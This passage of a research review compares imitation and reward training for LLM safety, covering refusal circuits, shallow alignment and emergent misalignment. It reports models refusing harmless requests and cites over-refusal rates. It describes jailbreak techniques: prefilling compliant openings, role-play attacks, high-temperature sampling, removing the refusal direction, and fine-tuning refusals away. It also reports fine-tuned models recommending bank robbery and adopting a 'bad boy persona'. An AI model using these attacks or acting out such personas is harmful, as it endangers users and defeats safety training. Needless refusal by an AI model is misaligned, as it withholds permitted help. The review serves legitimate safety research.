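A direction shows that a model separates the two kinds of prompt, but not which of its parts cause a refusal. To find those, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a harmful prompt, replaced the activation at one place with the one recorded on a harmless prompt, and measured

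$$\Delta=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{patched}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's logit for the likeliest refusal word minus its logit for the likeliest compliant one. Suppose $\mathcal{L}$ is 4 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. If the patch brings it down to −2, then $\Delta$ is 0.75, and that part of the model was doing much of the refusing. A negative value means that the part was holding refusal back.

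They first patched whole layers. Then, within the five most important layers, they tested the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. To choose which heads to test, they used a gradient-based estimate, which takes less computation than patching.

In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. This is unsurprising if ORPO is mostly imitation. Timing may partly explain why the reasoning direction differed more. The Gemma and Qwen models trained on reasoning always wrote some reasoning before answering, so whether they would refuse may not yet have been determined at the end of the prompt.

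Nguyen and colleagues link these internal differences to the attacks. In Llama's SFT model, one attention head had the largest effect (−0.33), and its effect was weaker after the other two kinds of training. Qwen relied on MLPs after all three kinds. The researchers suggest that attention heads are sensitive to wording, which would make a model that depends on them vulnerable to role-play attacks.

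Gemma doesn't fit this account well. Its SFT model spread refusal evenly over many parts but was still about as easy to break with role-play as Llama's. Its ORPO model spread refusal just as evenly and blocked every StrongREJECT attack. Something other than the layout of the circuit must explain why the two Gemma models differ in robustness.

The directions matter more for people who have a model's weights, since they can alter its activations directly. Subtracting the refusal direction from Gemma's ORPO model reduced needless refusals from 31.6% to 20.4% and raised successful attacks only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Doing the same to Qwen's SFT model raised successful attacks from 31.2% to 39.6%. These were single runs, and a determined attacker could intervene more forcefully.

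*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compares the published checkpoints of an OLMo model and finds almost no refusal in the base model. A working refusal direction is present after SFT, but interfering with it reduces refusals much less than it does after DPO and the later stages. The checkpoints differ in data as well as method, so the cause of this difference is uncertain. The paper also reports that training on more varied refusal wording can weaken this kind of attack. If reward training makes a model's refusals more uniform, as it made other answers in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, that might partly explain the difference.

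### Why refusals can be shallow

Many jailbreaks work by changing how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call a model's alignment shallow if it mainly alters the first few tokens of its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The chat model and its base model gave very different token probabilities at the start of a harmful answer, but similar ones later on.

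Starting a base model's answer with a refusal can make it much less likely to be harmful. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1% without any further training. For Gemma-7B, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught the base models how a refusal usually continues.

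If an attacker can write the first few words of a compliant answer, a shallowly aligned model tends to continue it. In these tests, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening got longer. Sampling many answers at a high temperature can have a similar effect, because eventually one of them starts without a refusal.

Qi and colleagues argue that SFT and RLHF both teach models to refuse at the start of a response, but not to recover once a harmful answer has begun. People who write example answers for SFT don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then switch to a refusal, so the training data contains no examples of recovery. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalised for how it would continue one.

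Skipping SFT would remove the first cause but not the second, so it might help a little. In the invented crime example, direct training would start with three times as many compliant openings. The model could learn from these to switch to a refusal partway through, if the reward model scored such answers above ones that kept complying. But the model can raise its reward more easily by changing its first few words, and once it does, it stops producing the compliant openings it would need to learn from. Nobody appears to have measured whether directly trained models end up with deeper refusals.

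Qi and colleagues made models more resistant to several common attacks by training them on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This remedy is itself a form of imitation. A developer who wanted to avoid imitation could instead supply harmful openings during reinforcement learning and reward the model for abandoning them.

Later work suggests that models often still recognise harm after they have stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply into the middle of a harmful answer, and the model's activations at those tokens clearly separated harmful text from harmless text. The separation improved as the answer went on. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) attributes shallow refusals to a lack of reasoning about why a request is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues used data from this work.

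*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current alignment as shallow. Its method tries to exploit that shallowness by training the model to assess a request and record a decision before it replies.

### Teaching the rules before rewarding their use

A model that reasons before answering is more likely to detect a disguised request. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason about the company's safety policy before answering. OpenAI started with a model it had trained to be helpful without any safety data. It added the relevant part of the policy to each prompt, had a model write its reasoning and an answer, and filtered the results. It then removed the policy text and fine-tuned the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, much as Anthropic had done with context distillation in 2021. Finally, it used reinforcement learning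 with a reward model that had access to the policy.

In this recipe, SFT teaches the model what the policy contains and how to apply it, while reinforcement learning makes the reasoning more effective. Teaching the policy with rewards alone would be hard, because the model would have to work out each of the policy's many specific provisions from scores that show only which answer was better.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wrote to o1 in a code that shifts each letter by 13 places, asking how to take payments that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the message, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models differ from o1 in far more than their safety training, so this comparison can't show what the SFT stage added.

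Researchers have since questioned parts of the approach. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) found no benefit from writing safety rules directly into training data. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies smaller models that learn safety reasoning from stronger ones, and attributes their remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model. If that is right, even SFT designed for safety leaves some of the base model's habits in place. Kim and colleagues used a light SFT stage with a narrower aim, leaving the reward to shape the model's conclusions.

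Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared imitation and rewards more directly. They used the prompts from STAR-1, a safety dataset whose answers came from DeepSeek-R1. One copy of each model imitated those answers, while another wrote its own and learned from a reward model's scores. Higher numbers are better in every column, and the last one is accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition:

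| Model and training | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (safety) | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| with SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| with reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| with SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| with reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning did modestly better throughout, but SFT's unreliability is more striking. Imitating a different safety dataset, SafeChain, lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. Training on the STAR-1 answers raised the distilled model's score by 0.39 but an IBM Granite model's by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's answers suit models that already write like DeepSeek's. Training a model on its own answers avoids this problem.

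Both starting models had already been through extensive fine-tuning, so this is evidence about how to train an existing assistant further. The researchers also didn't test targeted jailbreaks, so their results show that the models behaved more safely, but not that this behaviour was harder to break. AIR-Bench counts refusals of risky requests, and neither safety test would detect whether a model had begun to refuse harmless ones.

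Safety rewards can also reduce compliance with harmless requests. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and reduced compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, relative to the SFT model. A later training stage reversed about half of the increase in refusals and most of the drop in compliance.

### Does training on mathematics weaken refusals?

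Developers often train a model on mathematics or code after they have made it safe, and SFT at this point can undo some of their work. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that training with verifiable rewards does not. Their explanation starts from the ideal solution to KL-penalised training, in which each way of answering gains probability according to its chance of success. For a given prompt, the change in safety works out as

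$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]},\qquad w=e^{\,g/\beta}$$

where $s$ is the chance that a given way of answering is safe, $g$ is the chance that it earns the reward, and the covariance measures whether the two go together. If they are unrelated, the right-hand side is zero and safety stays the same.

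The result also implies that an unsafe base model would stay unsafe. The argument assumes that training reaches the ideal solution on every prompt, but a run on mathematics contains no requests for help with a crime, so how the model answers them depends on how it generalises.

For their experiments, Cho and colleagues gathered published models and trained some of their own. This table shows how often each model answered harmfully on the largest of their five test sets, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

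| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | rewards, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | rewards, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | rewards, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | rewards, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | rewards, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
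| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | rewards, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Across all five test sets, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after training with rewards and rose by about 25 points after SFT. On these 1,000 prompts, the improvement from training with rewards comes entirely from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with a lot of room to improve. The other four runs all got worse, by about 3 points on average, and the 32-billion-parameter model got worse by nearly 6.

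Training with rewards still did much less damage to that larger model than SFT did. But other groups had trained the two SFT models on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The test prompt also began every reply with an invitation to think step by step. Because that opening isn't a refusal, it could itself weaken shallow refusals, and it might not affect all the models equally.

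The most useful comparison for skipping SFT is between two of the reward-trained models. The one trained on mathematics from the Qwen2.5-7B base model answered 28.2% of the BeaverTails prompts harmfully, while one trained similarly from the instruction-tuned version did so 17.1% of the time. On a set of 100 harmful questions from Anthropic's data, the rates were 33% and 13%. The instruction-tuned model had been through its developer's whole alignment process, so the difference can't be attributed to SFT alone. Still, a developer who trains a base model directly with verifiable rewards should expect to add safety training separately.

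Preference rewards could in principle supply that training without SFT, but there is very little evidence on how well the resulting model would resist attacks. Mistral-Plus was trained this way, but its developers' safety test measured little more than how likely it was to swear.

### When bad behaviour spreads

Anyone who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, across four safety-aligned models, ORPO was the most effective method for removing refusals and DPO was the best at restoring them. Training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

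Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect with both SFT and reinforcement learning. They used SFT to train GPT-4o to imitate wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on the bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. They then used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. It also became more malicious in general, even though it received only scores and no examples to copy.

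Wang and colleagues repeated both the SFT and reinforcement learning experiments with "helpful-only" versions of the models, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. With SFT, the lack of refusal training made no clear difference to how far the bad behaviour spread. With reinforcement learning, the helpful-only model became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more when training uses the model's own answers. That fits the theory, since safety training leaves fewer malicious answers to reinforce.

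This is a warning for direct training. Like the helpful-only o3-mini, a base model has had no safety training, so a faulty reward might push it further off course than it would push an aligned model. But that o3-mini was a finished assistant in most other respects, and the study did not train a base model. The results also do not show whether SFT or reinforcement learning is more dangerous, because the two experiments used different models and training signals.

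In its written reasoning, the original o3-mini often noted that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes adopted another character instead, such as a "bad boy persona". Using features learned from pretraining text, the researchers also found an internal feature for a toxic persona. Adding it made GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Pretraining evidently supplies bad characters as well as good ones. A model that hasn't been trained to act as the assistant might adopt the bad ones more easily, although this is speculation.

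Emergent misalignment may be easier to prevent than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that it appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Once they controlled for answer length, much of the models' apparent speed of recovery disappeared. Their doubts concern fine-tuning on examples, and it is not known whether emergent misalignment caused by reinforcement learning is equally fragile.
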